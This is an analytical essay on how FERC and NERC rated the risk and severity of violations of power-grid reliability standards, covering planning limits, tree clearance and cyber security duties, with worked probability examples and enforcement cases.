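| FAC-011-1 R2 | Introduces the tests below, for operations | Medium | No tier |
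| R2.1 of both standards | Limits must keep the system stable with all equipment in service | Medium | High |
| R2.2 of both standards | Limits must keep it stable, without a cascade, after any single failure on a list | Medium | High |
| R2.2.1 to R2.2.3 of both standards | The list of single failures | Medium | Medium |
| FAC-010-1 R3.6 | How planners identify the limits that guard against a cascade | Lower | Medium |
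| FAC-011-1 R3.4 | How detailed the system models are | None | Lower |
| FAC-014-1 R5 and R5.1 | Sending limits to those who need them | Medium | High |
| FAC-014-1 R5.1.1 to R5.1.4 | Supporting information about the most important limits | Medium | Medium |

In its August proposal, FERC (2007) had planned to raise R2 and both sub-lists to High as well, arguing that a violation of R2.1 means the system is unreliable even before anything fails. That does not follow, because a company violates R2.1 when its method lacks the stability test, and the grid itself may still be stable.

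The final order argued more convincingly that a company can show its limits keep the system stable only by analysing the system, so R2.1 and R2.2 require more than a list of topics. FERC also compared them with two planning requirements, TPL-001-0 R1 and TPL-002-0 R1, that set similar tests and were already rated High. However, NERC had proposed High only for the first, and FERC had ordered the second raised to match, so the comparison rests partly on FERC's own earlier judgement.

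NERC filed the ten revised tiers on 1 April 2008. Nobody protested, and FERC (2008) approved them at the end of May.

### Time to correct a mistake

FERC called the time available for correcting a planning violation "irrelevant" to the tier. Taken literally, this ignores that the time available affects h, because a mistake may be corrected before the emergency comes. The planning clause requires NERC to assume that the emergency the plans are for occurs, but not that the mistake is still there when it does. FERC needed that second assumption but never stated it.

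Catching a planning fault before it reaches operation can greatly reduce its expected harm. Suppose a fault in the method for real-time limits causes $100 million of expected harm, the same as neglecting the critical protection (Duty B) in the first section. If the same fault in a planning method is just as dangerous once it reaches operation, but planners catch it first 90% of the time, the expected harm is $10 million. That is still twice the figure for the supporting check (Duty C). Planners would have to catch the fault 95% of the time to bring its expected harm down to Duty C's level.

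One reasonable defence of FERC's approach is that a regulator can set the tier by assuming the worst, that nobody will correct the violation, and later reduce the fine for a company that did, as it can with the degree of breach. This works only if someone actually reduces the fine, and it doesn't support FERC's claim that planning and operating violations are equally risky.

Progress Energy's argument has a different weakness, which FERC did not mention. The argument was about wrong forecasts and assumptions, and a demand forecast tends to improve as planners update it closer to the year it describes. R2.1 and R2.2, however, are about the method. If a method leaves out a test, every annual study will leave it out, and reviewers who use the same method may never notice. Progress Energy therefore probably overestimated how often planners would catch these mistakes.

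Planners can also correct a mistake too late. If they discover in the fifth year that an area needs new equipment, they may not be able to install it before demand outgrows the old equipment. Operators could still lower the limit, but less power would then get through.

Neither side had data on how long faulty methods stay in use. FirstEnergy was still using its 90% voltage floor when the blackout occurred, which shows that faulty methods can go uncorrected but not how often this happens.

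### Whether planning limits reach the control room

NERC had also argued that all the limits set under FAC-010-1 were for planning. If so, an incorrect limit could mislead a planner but not an operator. FERC replied that planning limits ensure reliable operation in real time.

The standards suggest that planners' work influenced operating limits but did not determine them. Reliability coordinators had their own method under FAC-011-1, so they did not just copy the planners' numbers. But planners gave them a list of combinations of failures that could make the grid unstable, and the coordinators decided which of the resulting limits to apply, so an error in that list could reach the control room. However, these combined failures come under R2.4 of FAC-010-1, which is not among the requirements that FERC changed. R2.1 and R2.2 deal with an intact system and with single failures.

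The evidence from 2003 has a similar problem. According to FERC, the planning standard that FirstEnergy violated corresponded to R2.3.3, which is also not among the ten changes. Only the missing voltage studies relate to R2.2.

Later events gave NERC's argument some support. A NERC drafting team proposed to retire the planning method, citing its "overall redundancy" with another planning standard, TPL-001-4. Under the plan in NERC's *Standards Impacted by the Retirement of FAC-010-3* (2017), planners would stop setting these limits. Reliability coordinators would set them and send them to planners at least once a year, and the team expected no gap in reliability. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2021) describes three requirements that the team wrote to keep planning and operating criteria coordinated. In March 2022, FERC (2022) approved the retirement after receiving no comments or protests.

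So the grid does not seem to need a separate set of planning limits, but that does not make bad planning studies harmless. FirstEnergy's failure was in its studies, and planners still have to do such studies under TPL-001-4, which belongs to the same family of standards that FERC used for comparison in 2007.

### Telling the neighbours

Suppose a reliability coordinator finds that a flow of more than 1,000 MW between two areas could cause a collapse, but does not tell the neighbouring coordinator. The neighbour may then approve a line repair or a large power sale that pushes the flow to 1,200 MW. R5 of FAC-014-1 is meant to prevent this by requiring coordinators and planners to send their limits to everyone who needs them for reliability.

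NERC defended a Medium tier for this duty. It agreed that failing to act on an exceeded limit would be dangerous, but argued that R5 only required sending information. If a company was not responsible for correcting the problem, NERC argued, not telling it would only make it harder for that company to monitor the grid. NERC and Ameren each pointed to a similar communication duty that was already Medium.

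FERC replied that R5 covers companies that need the limits for reliability, whereas NERC was describing companies that do not have to act on them. That was a fair correction, although a company may need a limit without having to act on it. FERC then said that failing to share the limits creates a risk because it impairs neighbours' ability to monitor the grid effectively. But impaired monitoring is almost exactly what the Medium definition describes. To justify a High rating, FERC had to show a link to a cascade, and it relied on the blackout report's findings on poor communication, as it had for the telecommunications duty in May.

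FERC's comparison was stronger. NERC itself had proposed a High rating for two requirements about providing and sharing the studies used to determine operating limits (IRO-004-1 R4 and R5). It is hard to see why sharing the studies should be rated High and sharing the resulting limits Medium. FERC said the Medium duties that NERC and Ameren had cited were different because they were not specifically about operating limits.

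R5 covers every operating limit, however, and only some of them guard against a cascade. FERC argued that ordinary limits protect equipment and that protecting equipment prevents cascades. By that reasoning, many maintenance duties would also be rated High. FERC could have rated withholding a limit High if the limit guards against a cascade and Medium otherwise. The industry's glossary already separated the two kinds of limit, though NERC would have had to split the requirement.

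### The cost of a tier that is too high

FERC rejected Progress Energy's warning about overcautious planners, saying that a tier only measures risk and does not determine what a company must do. This is true of the legal duty, but it does not answer the warning, because the tier helps set the fine. There would be little point in raising the tier if a higher fine had no effect on behaviour.

FERC's stronger argument was that Progress Energy had not identified any specific problem with how the planning standards affect the capacity available for moving power. In the earlier example, the correct limit for the two lines is 1,000 MW. A nervous planner might choose 900 MW, which takes 100 MW out of use without making the company any more compliant. The planner benefits from this only if it is unclear whether inspectors would accept 1,000 MW. A high tier therefore does the most damage where companies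 cannot tell exactly what compliance requires, and a clearer requirement would reduce the damage without lowering the tier.

The ISO/RTO Council, a group of regional grid operators, made a related complaint soon afterwards. It feared that FERC would treat any flow above one of the most important limits as a violation unless some equipment had just failed, which it said would force operators to hold capacity back and so increase congestion and costs. FERC's *Order on Rehearing and Clarification* (2008) confirmed that exceeding such a limit was not a violation if operators corrected it within 30 minutes. This applied until FERC had acted on a survey NERC was doing. The order did not concern tiers, and FERC did not say whether it accepted the claim about costs. The mechanism is plausible in both cases, but neither Progress Energy nor the Council seems to have quantified its effect.

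Progress Energy also warned that high tiers draw effort away from other duties. The size of this effect depends on how many duties are in the High tier. FERC raised only six of the 72 to High, so the effect in this case was probably small. It would be larger if FERC applied the same reasoning to every duty that could contribute to a blackout.

### Where contribution stops

Almost any duty can contribute to a blackout if enough other things go wrong. FERC narrowed which planning duties counted as contributing to one by distinguishing performance tests from lists of topics. A requirement that limits must keep the grid stable moved to High. The list of failures to consider stayed at Medium, and the sentence introducing those failures got no tier.

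FERC used the same distinction to answer Ameren. The equipment-rating requirements with Lower and Medium tiers covered documents, methods and administrative tasks, and did not oblige anyone to show that the whole system would stay stable.

This keeps many duties out of the High tier, but it sorts requirements more by their form than by the harm from violating them. R2.2 applies only to the failures on its list. If a planner leaves the loss of a line off the list, the limit comes out at 2,000 MW, the same as if the planner had listed it but never tested for it. The two omissions are equally dangerous, yet the duty to list is rated Medium and the duty to test is rated High. The difference may not matter much in practice, because an enforcer could treat the missing line as a violation of R2.2 as well.

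FERC made a similar distinction under R5, where it left the "supporting information" at Medium. Judging by the 2017 draft of a successor standard, this information can include the value of the limit, the equipment it depends on and the failure it guards against. Some of this is important, because a neighbour who knows that a limit exists but not its value cannot stay below it.

The performance test also doesn't explain why R5 itself is High, because sending someone a number is not a test of how the grid performs. For R5, FERC relied on the blackout report and on the fact that the information was about operating limits. It therefore used one boundary for planning and another for communication, and gave no general rule for how indirect a contribution to a blackout can be.

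A better rule might be to ask whether the violation also disables the safeguards that would otherwise catch it. An operator who relies on a faulty limit of 2,000 MW can watch the screens carefully, follow every procedure and still see nothing wrong at 1,600 MW. Monitoring also fails when a neighbour was never told about a limit. By contrast, if a company uses a sound method but describes its models badly, operators still get the right limits and can respond to them. This rule would support a High rating for R2.1, R2.2 and the more important half of R5. It would probably also put the list of failures in the High tier, which FERC decided against. NERC came close to this reasoning when it accepted that operating to an incorrect real-time limit could directly lead to a cascade.

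### What counts as a cascade

The High tier also depends on how a cascade is defined, and the same order addressed a dispute over the definition. The industry's glossary defined "Cascading" as an uncontrolled, successive loss of equipment that causes a widespread interruption and that nobody can stop from spreading beyond "an area predetermined by studies". NERC proposed a new term, "Cascading Outages", with nearly the same definition but without "by studies".

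In its August proposal, FERC objected that the area could be almost any size. Some people took it to be the few pieces of equipment that local protective relays would disconnect. Others took it to be everything that one balancing authority operates, so a whole balancing authority could go dark without the outage counting as a cascade. FERC proposed the narrow reading, under which any loss beyond what the primary or backup relays would disconnect after the first fault was a cascade.

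NERC and several utilities replied that far too many outages would count as cascades under FERC's reading. Operators sometimes deliberately cut off customers, manually or through automatic schemes, to keep the rest of the grid running. Even an outage that they contained exactly as planned could then count as a cascade. NERC said that planning studies on this basis would be prohibitively expensive.

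MidAmerican Energy, a utility, suggested that the planning standards instead set a numerical limit on how much demand a given failure may interrupt, such as 1,000 MW. It said losing that much would be significant but no more than the total demand in most balancing authorities' areas.

A numerical threshold would be much easier to apply than an undefined area, and companies could check it in advance. But it measures the size of an outage, and a cascade is dangerous because nobody can control it. The threshold would include a deliberate cut of 1,500 MW made to save a region but exclude an uncontrolled failure that happened to stop at 800 MW, even though the next one might not stop there. Two trade associations, the Edison Electric Institute and the American Public Power Association, argued that "uncontrolled" was the key word in the definition, and I think that is closer to right.

 

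FERC dropped its own reading and declined MidAmerican's, partly because the extent of an outage can vary and partly because MidAmerican had raised a new issue. It sent NERC's definition back, saying that without the words "by studies", a company could simply decide that an outage was allowed to spread to the edge of its own territory. It suggested that NERC develop criteria for how far an outage can spread before it becomes a cascade. NERC instead withdrew the new term and went back to "Cascading", whose definition still had no numeric limit. FERC accepted this in March 2009, according to the Federal Register (2009).

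Restoring "by studies" brought back engineering judgement, but it made the definition depend on the quality of the planning. A planner with poor studies may draw the area too large, and a failure that should count as a cascade will then look contained. A threshold in megawatts would avoid this problem, but NERC would still have to decide how likely a violation must be to cause a loss of 1,000 MW before the duty belongs in the High tier.

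## Tree clearance on less critical power lines

In the dispute over sharing operating limits, FERC could have split the duty by how critical each limit was. NERC later tried a similar split for tree clearance. Its standard FAC-003 requires transmission line owners to keep trees and other plants from growing too close to their lines. Version 2 divided this duty in two, and NERC proposed a High tier for lines already identified as critical and a Medium tier for the rest. In March 2013, FERC ordered a High tier for both.

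### Why one tree contact leads to another

A line that carries more current gets hotter and sags. If a tree has grown beneath it, electricity can jump the gap, and protective equipment then disconnects the line. The current shifts to neighbouring lines, which also heat up and sag, perhaps into other trees. The current version of NERC's standard, *FAC-003-5 Transmission Vegetation Management*, contrasts this with lightning, animals, vehicles and falling trees. These can also disconnect a line, but they are no more likely to do so when the grid is heavily loaded, so one such failure does not make the next more likely.

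The standard therefore prioritizes trees that grow into lines, although trees also fall on lines fairly often. Reisinger (2025), in *Enforcement Explained*, counts about 28 outages a year since 2020 from trees that fell onto lines from outside the owner's corridor, which the standard does not cover. Reisinger is a lawyer at ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards.

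Four 345-kilovolt (kV) lines disconnected after touching trees in the 2003 blackout, according to FERC's proposal for the new standard, *Revisions to Reliability Standard for Transmission Vegetation Management* (2012). The second, third and fourth to fail were the Harding-Chamberlin, Hanna-Juniper and Star-South Canton lines. On 10 August 1996, a blackout that affected 7.5 million people in fourteen states in western North America began when the 500 kV Keeler-Allston line touched a tree.

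### The same duty in two tiers

Version 1 of the standard, which took effect in 2007, had a single clearance programme for all covered lines. NERC rated both the programme and the duty to carry out the yearly work plan High. According to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*, the work plan duty was at issue when Baltimore Gas & Electric reported in 2008 that it had let a tree get too close to a line.

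Version 2 set a minimum distance for each voltage and made any tree inside it a violation, even if nothing happened. NERC estimated the chance of electricity jumping that distance at about one in a million. FERC accepted the method but ordered tests, because nobody had measured one of the inputs. The harm therefore depends on the degree of breach, since a tree just inside the limit is almost harmless but one that touches the line will disconnect it.

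Requirement R1 covered lines that were part of an interconnection reliability operating limit, which guards against cascading outages, or part of a major transfer path in the West. Requirement R2 covered the others. Because the standard applied to lines below 200 kV only if they were critical, every R2 line ran at 200 kV or more. Owners had to do the same thing under both requirements.

NERC argued that R2 lines had less potential "by definition" to cause a cascade, and that separate tiers would help owners understand the risk. It also wanted to avoid combining duties that carried different levels of risk in one requirement. FERC was not convinced, and asked NERC to explain why losing an R2 line was unlikely to lead to a cascade. It also noted that NERC had not said how many lines or miles of line would move down from High.

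The replies appear in Order No. 777, published in the Federal Register as *Revisions to Reliability Standard for Transmission Vegetation Management* (2013). NERC said it had nothing to add to its original filing and repeated that R2 lines were "comparatively less operationally significant". Duke Energy and Manitoba Hydro also opposed a High tier. Duke inferred from the definition of the critical limits that a line outside them must be less dangerous.

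A group of trade associations made the most careful argument. They did not dispute that R2 lines could be involved in a cascade, but said the test for Medium was whether a cascade was likely, not just possible. They added that the industry had broadly supported the two tiers.

### What FERC said about likelihood

The dispute was entirely about h, the chance that a violation leads to a cascade. Nobody claimed that owners were less likely to neglect R2 lines, which would have been an argument about v.

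FERC treated h as relevant. The Medium definition requires a cascade to be unlikely, and FERC applied that requirement as written. A cascade can be less likely from an R2 line than from an R1 line and still not be unlikely, and FERC said that NERC and its supporters had only repeated that comparison.

But FERC did not find that a cascade was likely either, and it never estimated the chance. It put the burden of proof on NERC, found that NERC had not met it, and then applied the cause-or-contribute test for a High tier. Lines outside the critical group had contributed to the blackouts of 1996 and 2003, which FERC took as support for that tier. It also cited its guidelines on consistency within a standard and between similar requirements.

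FERC was right that NERC had answered a different question, but FERC's own question was not quite the right one either. FERC asked why an outage on an R2 line would not lead to a cascade. A violation begins earlier, when a tree gets too close to the line, and many such trees never cause an outage. The chance that a violation leads to a cascade is therefore smaller than the chance FERC asked about, for both R1 and R2 lines.

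The consistency argument is weak, because two owners can have identical duties on lines whose failure would cause very different amounts of damage. NERC had separated the lines because it thought they differed.

The past blackouts are better evidence, although they can't be used to measure h for trees or for poor communications. They also don't contradict NERC's comparison. If nine in ten covered lines fell under R2, and three of the four lines that hit trees in a blackout were R2 lines, each R1 line would still be three times as likely to have been involved. NERC could then be right that R1 lines are more dangerous, even if FERC was right that leaving R2 lines in a lower tier is unsafe. The missing count of lines would have helped to show how much the danger differed between the two groups.

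The blackouts do show that lines left off a list of critical lines could still cause harm. Even here FERC had to use approximations, because the labels in R1 did not exist in the same form at the time. For 2003, it relied on operators not having monitored at least three of the four lines as a "flowgate", a label it thought could be viewed as equivalent to those in R1. For 1996, it relied on the western grid's catalogue of important paths, which had left out Keeler-Allston. Planners using the 2013 rules might have labelled some of these lines critical.

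The same order contains two stronger objections to the label, which FERC did not use when it discussed the tier. The first is that an owner might not know which of its lines were critical. NERC assumed owners could get this information under FAC-014, the standard on sharing limits, but FERC found that the standard did not require anyone to tell them. Different tiers could hardly help owners understand the risk if nobody had to say which tier a line was in.

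The second is that planners make mistakes. A joint report by FERC and NERC staff had found that failure to designate critical limits properly was a major cause of the September 2011 blackout in the Southwest. FERC accepted NERC's assurance that it was working on the problem. But if a line's designation as critical determines its tier, a planner who overlooks a critical line also lowers the penalty for letting trees grow under it.

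### Three lines into a city

Losing a line can be harmless on its own but still turn another line's outage into a blackout. In an invented example, a city needs 1,500 megawatts (MW) at all times. Lines A and B can carry 1,000 MW each, and line C can carry 500 MW. Power divides among the working lines in proportion to their capacity.

| Lines out of service | Capacity left | Result |
|---|---|---|
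| None | 2,500 MW | 1,000 MW to spare |
| C | 2,000 MW | 500 MW to spare |
| A or B | 1,500 MW | Nothing to spare |
| Any two | 500 or 1,000 MW | The remaining line overloads and the city goes dark |

Losing any two of the lines blacks out the city, whether or not C is one of them. But a planner who considers the loss of one line at a time will call A and B critical and C less so.

Suppose a tree has grown under C. C normally carries 300 MW and sags far enough to touch the tree only above 400 MW, so the tree can stand there for years without causing trouble. But if A fails, C's share rises to 500 MW, C touches the tree, and the city loses power. Without the tree, B and C would have carried the whole load.

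If A or B is out of service 2% of the time, lightning that disconnects C at a random moment has a 2% chance of blacking out the city. The tree touches C only when A or B is out, so every contact causes a blackout. Treating the tree like lightning therefore underestimates the chance that a contact causes a blackout by a factor of fifty.

The same reasoning does not apply to every line outside the critical group. If a line only connects one wind farm to the grid, losing it cuts off the wind farm but does not push more power onto C or any other line. R2 put both kinds of line in the same group.

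### From two requirements to one

NERC made the change, and later penalty notices list R2 as High. Once both requirements had the same rating, there was little reason to keep them separate. The version in force since 1 April 2024 puts all covered lines under R1, rated High, and marks R2 as reserved for future use.

NERC may have merged the requirements for a reason other than FERC's decision on the tier. It was also abolishing the critical limits that planners set, and the old requirements depended on those limits. When it consulted the industry on that project, NERC listed FAC-003 among the standards that would have to change as a result. NERC's *Justification for Retirement of FAC-010-3* also rejects deciding which equipment needs extra cyber protection based on the limits that reliability coordinators set, partly because those limits can be temporary or arise suddenly. The same reasoning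 fits trees well, since an owner who learns in July that a line has become critical cannot clear several years of growth under it by August.

NERC has kept the distinction in its data. Owners who report an outage caused by a tree must say whether planners expect the loss of that line to cause instability or a cascade. NERC uses the answer to learn about outages, but it no longer affects the tier.

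The other duties in the standard kept lower tiers. Yearly inspections and completing the work plan are Medium, and documenting the clearance strategy is Lower. Telling the control centre about a tree that could cause a fault at any moment is also Medium, although NERC calls this duty the final line of defence. That rating is hard to reconcile with FERC's earlier decision to rate the sharing of operating limits High. Operators who aren't told about the tree have no reason to reduce the flow or switch the line off.

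### How enforcers judged tree violations after 2020

From January 2020 to August 2025, NERC and its regional bodies settled eight violations of R2, according to Reisinger. They judged that about 58% of the FAC-003 violations they settled in that period posed a serious risk to the grid, and penalties averaged more than $200,000 per violation. Both figures were the highest for any NERC standard outside cyber security.

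The 58% covers only settled cases, so it is not the share of all tree violations that were serious. WECC, the regional body for the West, lists serious risks and contacts with vegetation among the cases that need a full notice of penalty. Less dangerous violations, such as a gap in the paperwork, can take a simpler route and may never reach a settlement. There are probably also so few settled cases that two or three could change the percentage noticeably.

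Three penalty notices, NERC (2021), NERC (2024) and NERC (2025), describe violations of R2 in which a tree put a line out of service. All three cases had a High tier and the worst score for degree of breach.

| Owner and date of outage | Line | Assessed risk | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Valley Electric, September 2018 | 345 kV, part of a network | Serious | $300,000, including a second violation |
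| Grande Prairie Wind, June 2023 | 345 kV, serving one wind farm | Moderate | $100,000 |
| PPL Electric Utilities, August 2023 | 500 kV, near a nuclear plant | Serious | $400,000 |

Ohio Valley Electric's line sagged into a 30-foot cedar on a 97-degree day while carrying only 46% of its rated load. The company had planned to clear that stretch that year but had not done so. Its second violation was failing to finish the year's inspections, which stopped after a helicopter crash, according to the Troutman Energy Report. ReliabilityFirst judged that violation serious too, although the inspection duty is rated only Medium. FERC declined to review the penalty, so it took effect.

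At PPL, a cherry tree nearly 29 feet tall reached a loop of wire beside a transmission pole. The company had surveyed the site by laser in 2022 and 2023, but its computer model left out such loops, so nobody saw the danger. The line was carrying 41% of its normal rating and stayed out of service for about ten hours. It was one of three 500 kV routes out of the part of the grid that serves a reactor at the Susquehanna nuclear plant, and losing it doubles or triples the flow on one of the others.

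Nothing else failed, partly because operators were already running the grid to survive the loss of any one line. ReliabilityFirst still called the risk serious, because a second failure during those ten hours could have caused harm. The invented example involves the same danger, and the line in this case fell under R2.

Grande Prairie Wind's case supports NERC's position. The outage lasted about 23 hours, but the line served a single wind farm, which was not generating at the time because there was too little wind. The Midwest Reliability Organization, the regional body in charge, noted that losing the line would not push more power onto other lines and that the line was not part of a critical operating limit. FERC had refused to include that same distinction in the tier.

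These results do not establish that the single tier was right. R2 was rated High throughout, so they cannot show what owners would have done under a Medium rating. In the two serious cases, ReliabilityFirst reasoned from what a second failure might have done, much as FERC had, so its verdicts are not independent evidence of how often cascades follow. The results do suggest that Medium would have been too low for some R2 lines. They also show that enforcers consider a line's position after a violation, when they know which line it was and what else was in service.

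Because that judgement is left until later, the tier doesn't help an owner with one crew and two overgrown lines decide which to clear first. The owner has to guess how an enforcer would assess each line, although a fourfold gap between penalties gives it some idea. NERC could build more of that judgement into the tier by asking whether losing the line would push power onto other lines. A line that serves one wind farm could then be Medium, and PPL's line would stay High whether or not a planner had called it critical.

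## Cyber security rules where one lapse is enough

An attacker looks for the weak point in a utility's computers, whereas an uncut tree grows whether or not the line above it matters much. This changes how a regulator can estimate h, the likelihood of harm given a violation. NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) contrasts cyber risk with weather and mechanical faults because cyber risk comes from "motivated, intelligent, and adaptable human adversaries", who change their methods as defences improve.

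Suppose a utility must secure all 100 access points where traffic can enter its network, but secures only 99. A fault that strikes one point at random has a 1% chance of hitting the unsecured one, but an attacker who tries every point will find it.

Past frequencies are therefore a poor guide to h. If nobody has ever broken in through a certain kind of access point, attackers may have had easier ways in. Once utilities close those, attackers turn to whatever is still neglected, so violating a duty can become dangerous even if past violations never led to a break-in.

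The violation likelihood, v, can also affect h. An attacker has more reason to work on exploiting a weakness that many utilities share, because the same method can be used against all of them. A lapse may therefore be more dangerous because it is common, which is the exception Becker allowed.

### Four duties that were not "administrative"

NERC's cyber security rules are called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. FERC approved the first eight in January 2008 but found that nine of their duties had no tier. NERC proposed the Lower tier for all nine, but FERC raised four of them to Medium on 27 January 2009.

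| Duty | What FERC relied on |
|---|---|
| Protect information about critical computer systems, such as network diagrams and recovery plans (CIP-003-1 R4.1) | Blackout report; consistency within the standard |
| Protect the equipment that controls and monitors access to the network (CIP-005-1 R1.5) | Blackout report; consistency within the standard; NERC's definition of the tier |
| Give people only the access their work requires (CIP-007-1 R5.1) | Consistency within the standard |
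| Change each password at least once a year (CIP-007-1 R5.3.3) | Consistency with similar standards |

FERC believed that these duties "provide significant protections for Cyber Assets" and were not simply "administrative", the word that defines the Lower tier. It added that a Medium rating was consistent with the blackout report and fitted better with the tiers of related duties.

A missed password change is harmless enough for the Lower tier only if nobody is trying to break in. The Lower label was tempting because changing a password, like the yearly chemical inventory in the first section, is a routine task with a deadline, and missing the deadline usually does no harm. But an attacker may be waiting to use an old password, a risk that a late inventory doesn't carry.

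FERC did not explain this reasoning, and its citations were imprecise. The text of the order relied on the blackout report for all four duties, but the appendix listed that report for only two. The appendix also listed NERC's definition for only one duty, although calling a duty "not administrative" is an argument about that definition. The conclusion was still sound. FERC did not discuss whether any of the four duties should be rated High.

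### Met or wholly failed

The next dispute was about Violation Severity Levels, NERC's scale for how badly a duty was breached. In June 2009 NERC proposed 118 sets of levels for 171 cyber security duties. FERC's *Order Addressing Violation Severity Level Assignments for Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2010), issued on 18 March, approved the sets but required changes to 57 of them. It also added two guidelines that apply only to cyber security.

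One guideline covers duties where "a single lapse in protection can compromise computer network security". FERC called this the "weakest link" characteristic and said that such duties "should apply binary rather than gradated" levels. A utility either meets the duty or fails it completely, and any failure counts as Severe, the highest level.

FERC applied this approach to 24 duties. One requires a yearly check of every access point for weaknesses, and a utility that misses one point now gets the same score as a utility that checks none. Another requires training within 90 days for everyone with access to critical systems, so one untrained contractor is enough for a Severe score.

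There is some logic to this, because FERC grades a breach by degree only where partial performance has some value for reliability. An operator who does eleven of twelve valve tests probably has a sound valve. But if securing 99 of 100 access points gives no protection, there is no partial success to grade.

FERC was also strict about lateness, for a different reason. Utilities had 30 days to document an approved exception to their security policy. NERC would have scored a delay of up to 59 days as Lower and reserved Severe for 120 days. FERC made everything after day 30 Severe, because utilities might take a lenient scale as a sign that delay was acceptable and there was hardly any record of how punctual they had been. A lack of data does little to justify treating a document that is one day late like one that never appears, and a late document is not a weakest link. FERC said NERC could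 return with evidence for a more gradual scale.

### The 99 percent objection

Three trade associations asked FERC to reconsider. They argued that a utility checking 99 percent of its access points should not score the same as one checking few or none. A utility that knew it could not finish might stop checking, since further work would not improve its score.

FERC's *Order on Rehearing*, issued in December 2010, rejected the request. It compared partial compliance to a submarine diving with one hatch open. Planners design the grid to survive the loss of any single line or plant, but one open access point may give an attacker control of a whole system.

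The strength of this argument depends on how thorough the attacker is. The table gives the chance of a break-in for a network with 100 access points, assuming that an attacker who tries an unsecured point always gets in.

| Unsecured points | Attacker tries one point | Attacker tries 20 points | Attacker tries all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

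FERC's rule fits the right-hand column, where the number of lapses makes no difference, and the associations' percentages fit the column for a single try. Between those columns, the danger from one lapse is far out of proportion to its share of the access points, but ten lapses are still worse than one. A scale with a large penalty for the first lapse and a smaller one for each additional lapse would fit most attackers better than either proposal.

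FERC objected that any scale based on percentages would require utilities to count access points, whose number may change during the year, and auditors to check the count. The percentages still would not show which utility was safer, because one unsecured point can matter more than ten others.

FERC relied on enforcers' discretion to address the risk that utilities would give up. Both duties in the associations' main examples were in the Medium tier, where the starting fine for a Severe violation ranged from $10,000 to $335,000. An enforcer could therefore fine the utility that checked 99 points far less than the one that checked none. That helps, but the utility has to guess in advance how much credit it will get for the 99 it checked.

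The associations also argued that networks have layers, so an intruder who passes one unmonitored point may meet several monitored ones before reaching anything important. FERC agreed that layered defences are safer and had told NERC in 2008 to require them, but NERC had not yet filed the change. Since the rules in force required only a single boundary, FERC scored utilities on that boundary and left any further layers to be considered when the fine was set.

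By then the argument was mostly about future versions of the standards. NERC had already made the 57 changes, which FERC (2010) approved by letter in September, and a newer version had replaced the one in dispute.

The tiers also fit poorly with FERC's reasoning that one lapse could lead to "systemic critical infrastructure consequences". FERC put duties in the High tier when a poor telecommunications link or an overgrown tree could contribute to a blackout, yet the duties to monitor access points and check them for weaknesses stayed at Medium. Of the 171 cyber duties, 100 carried a starting fine of at most $25,000 and only two could reach $1 million. Scoring every lapse as Severe raises a fine within its tier's range, but not above it. For example, the duty to keep records of the network boundary and its access points was in the Lower tier, so even a Severe violation had a starting fine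 of no more than $25,000.

### Writing it down and doing it

Under FERC's other guideline, severity levels for duties that combine an action with its documentation "should account for their interdependence". FERC had already refused to assign a mixed duty a lower tier because part of it was paperwork. This guideline dealt with how to score a utility that had done only one of the two parts.

NERC wanted separate severity levels for a utility that acted without documenting and one that documented without acting. FERC had recommended something similar in 2008, when it worried about companies that wrote good plans and never carried them out. But FERC made an exception for cyber security and ordered changes to 17 sets of levels. In several of the revised sets, such as the one for the duty to have a programme for protecting information about critical systems, failing either to document or to act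 is Severe.

FERC's example was the duty to control electronic access to a network. It argued that a utility is not secure if it writes procedures but does not follow them. A utility that sets up controls without written procedures depends on an employee's memory, and may configure the controls incorrectly after someone changes the equipment. The associations replied that a missing record is often just human error and that a control can work without one.

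Both sides were right, but about different documents. Written instructions affect whether the next person sets the controls correctly, so missing instructions raise h. A record that someone completed a step last March mainly helps an auditor. FERC answered that, for these duties, a record is the only way to verify that the step happened at the right time. This argument concerns p, the chance of detection, and is a good reason to penalise missing records, since a utility could otherwise hide a violation by keeping none. It does not make a missing record as dangerous as a missing control. FERC softened the rule by accepting automatic, date-stamped computer logs as evidence if they contain enough detail.

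### Ranking the system instead of the duty

The early standards divided computer systems into critical ones, which had to meet all the rules, and the rest, which had to meet none. FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) instead approved three categories, which determine the owner's duties. High impact covers the systems of large control centres, Medium covers those of other control centres and of the more important power plants and substations, and Low covers all other systems that could affect the grid within 15 minutes.

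The duties kept their own tiers. NERC proposed 32 tier assignments for version 5 of the rules, and FERC raised two of them from Lower to Medium. One ranking therefore decides whether a cyber duty applies to a given system, and another helps set the fine for breaking it.

The same lapse is less dangerous at a 20 MW generator than at a control centre that runs half a region. Ranking the systems by importance can account for this difference, which ranking duties cannot do. The California cogeneration companies made this point in 2007, and NERC made it about tree clearance. FERC would not let a duty's tier vary in either case, but eight months after its tree decision it let the duties themselves vary with the system's importance.

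Owners can also respond to a system's rank by making the system less dangerous. Version 5 puts a plant's shared control system in the Medium category if it could shut down 1,500 MW or more, about the reserve that an average grid operator keeps for emergencies. A plant with two 800 MW units on one control network exceeds that threshold. If the owner separates the networks, no single system can shut down more than 800 MW, and both systems fall into the Low category. According to NERC, many owners made such changes. A higher fine for breaking a security duty gives owners no reason to separate their networks, because the duty is the same however the plant is wired.

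The drawback is that mistakes in the ranking have worse consequences. If NERC had kept its split for tree clearance, an owner whose critical line was wrongly left off the list would have had the same duty but a lower fine. A computer system wrongly placed in Low is exempt from many of the duties, so one error can remove several safeguards at once. NERC's *VRF and VSL Justifications* (2013) reasonably assigned a High tier to the duty to categorise systems, because the compromise of a wrongly categorised system could have effects "up to and including cascading disturbances".

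In 2013 FERC found that version 5 contained no specific controls for low-impact systems and no objective way to judge the controls an owner chose, and it told NERC to fix this. By 2022 owners needed a security plan for each low-impact site, covering staff awareness, physical access, electronic access, incident response and portable devices. The plan applies to the site as a whole because there are millions of individual devices, and NERC feared that listing them all would draw attention away from more important systems. The gap between categories remained wide. FERC (2023) ordered new rules for monitoring traffic inside the networks of all high-impact systems and of medium-impact systems with outside connections, but for low-impact systems it asked only for a study.

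### Many small systems at once

An owner who gives two 800 MW units separate systems reduces the damage that one faulty system can do. But because the categories assess one system at a time, each system now has fewer protections than a shared one would have needed, and an attacker who gets into both can still shut down 1,600 MW.

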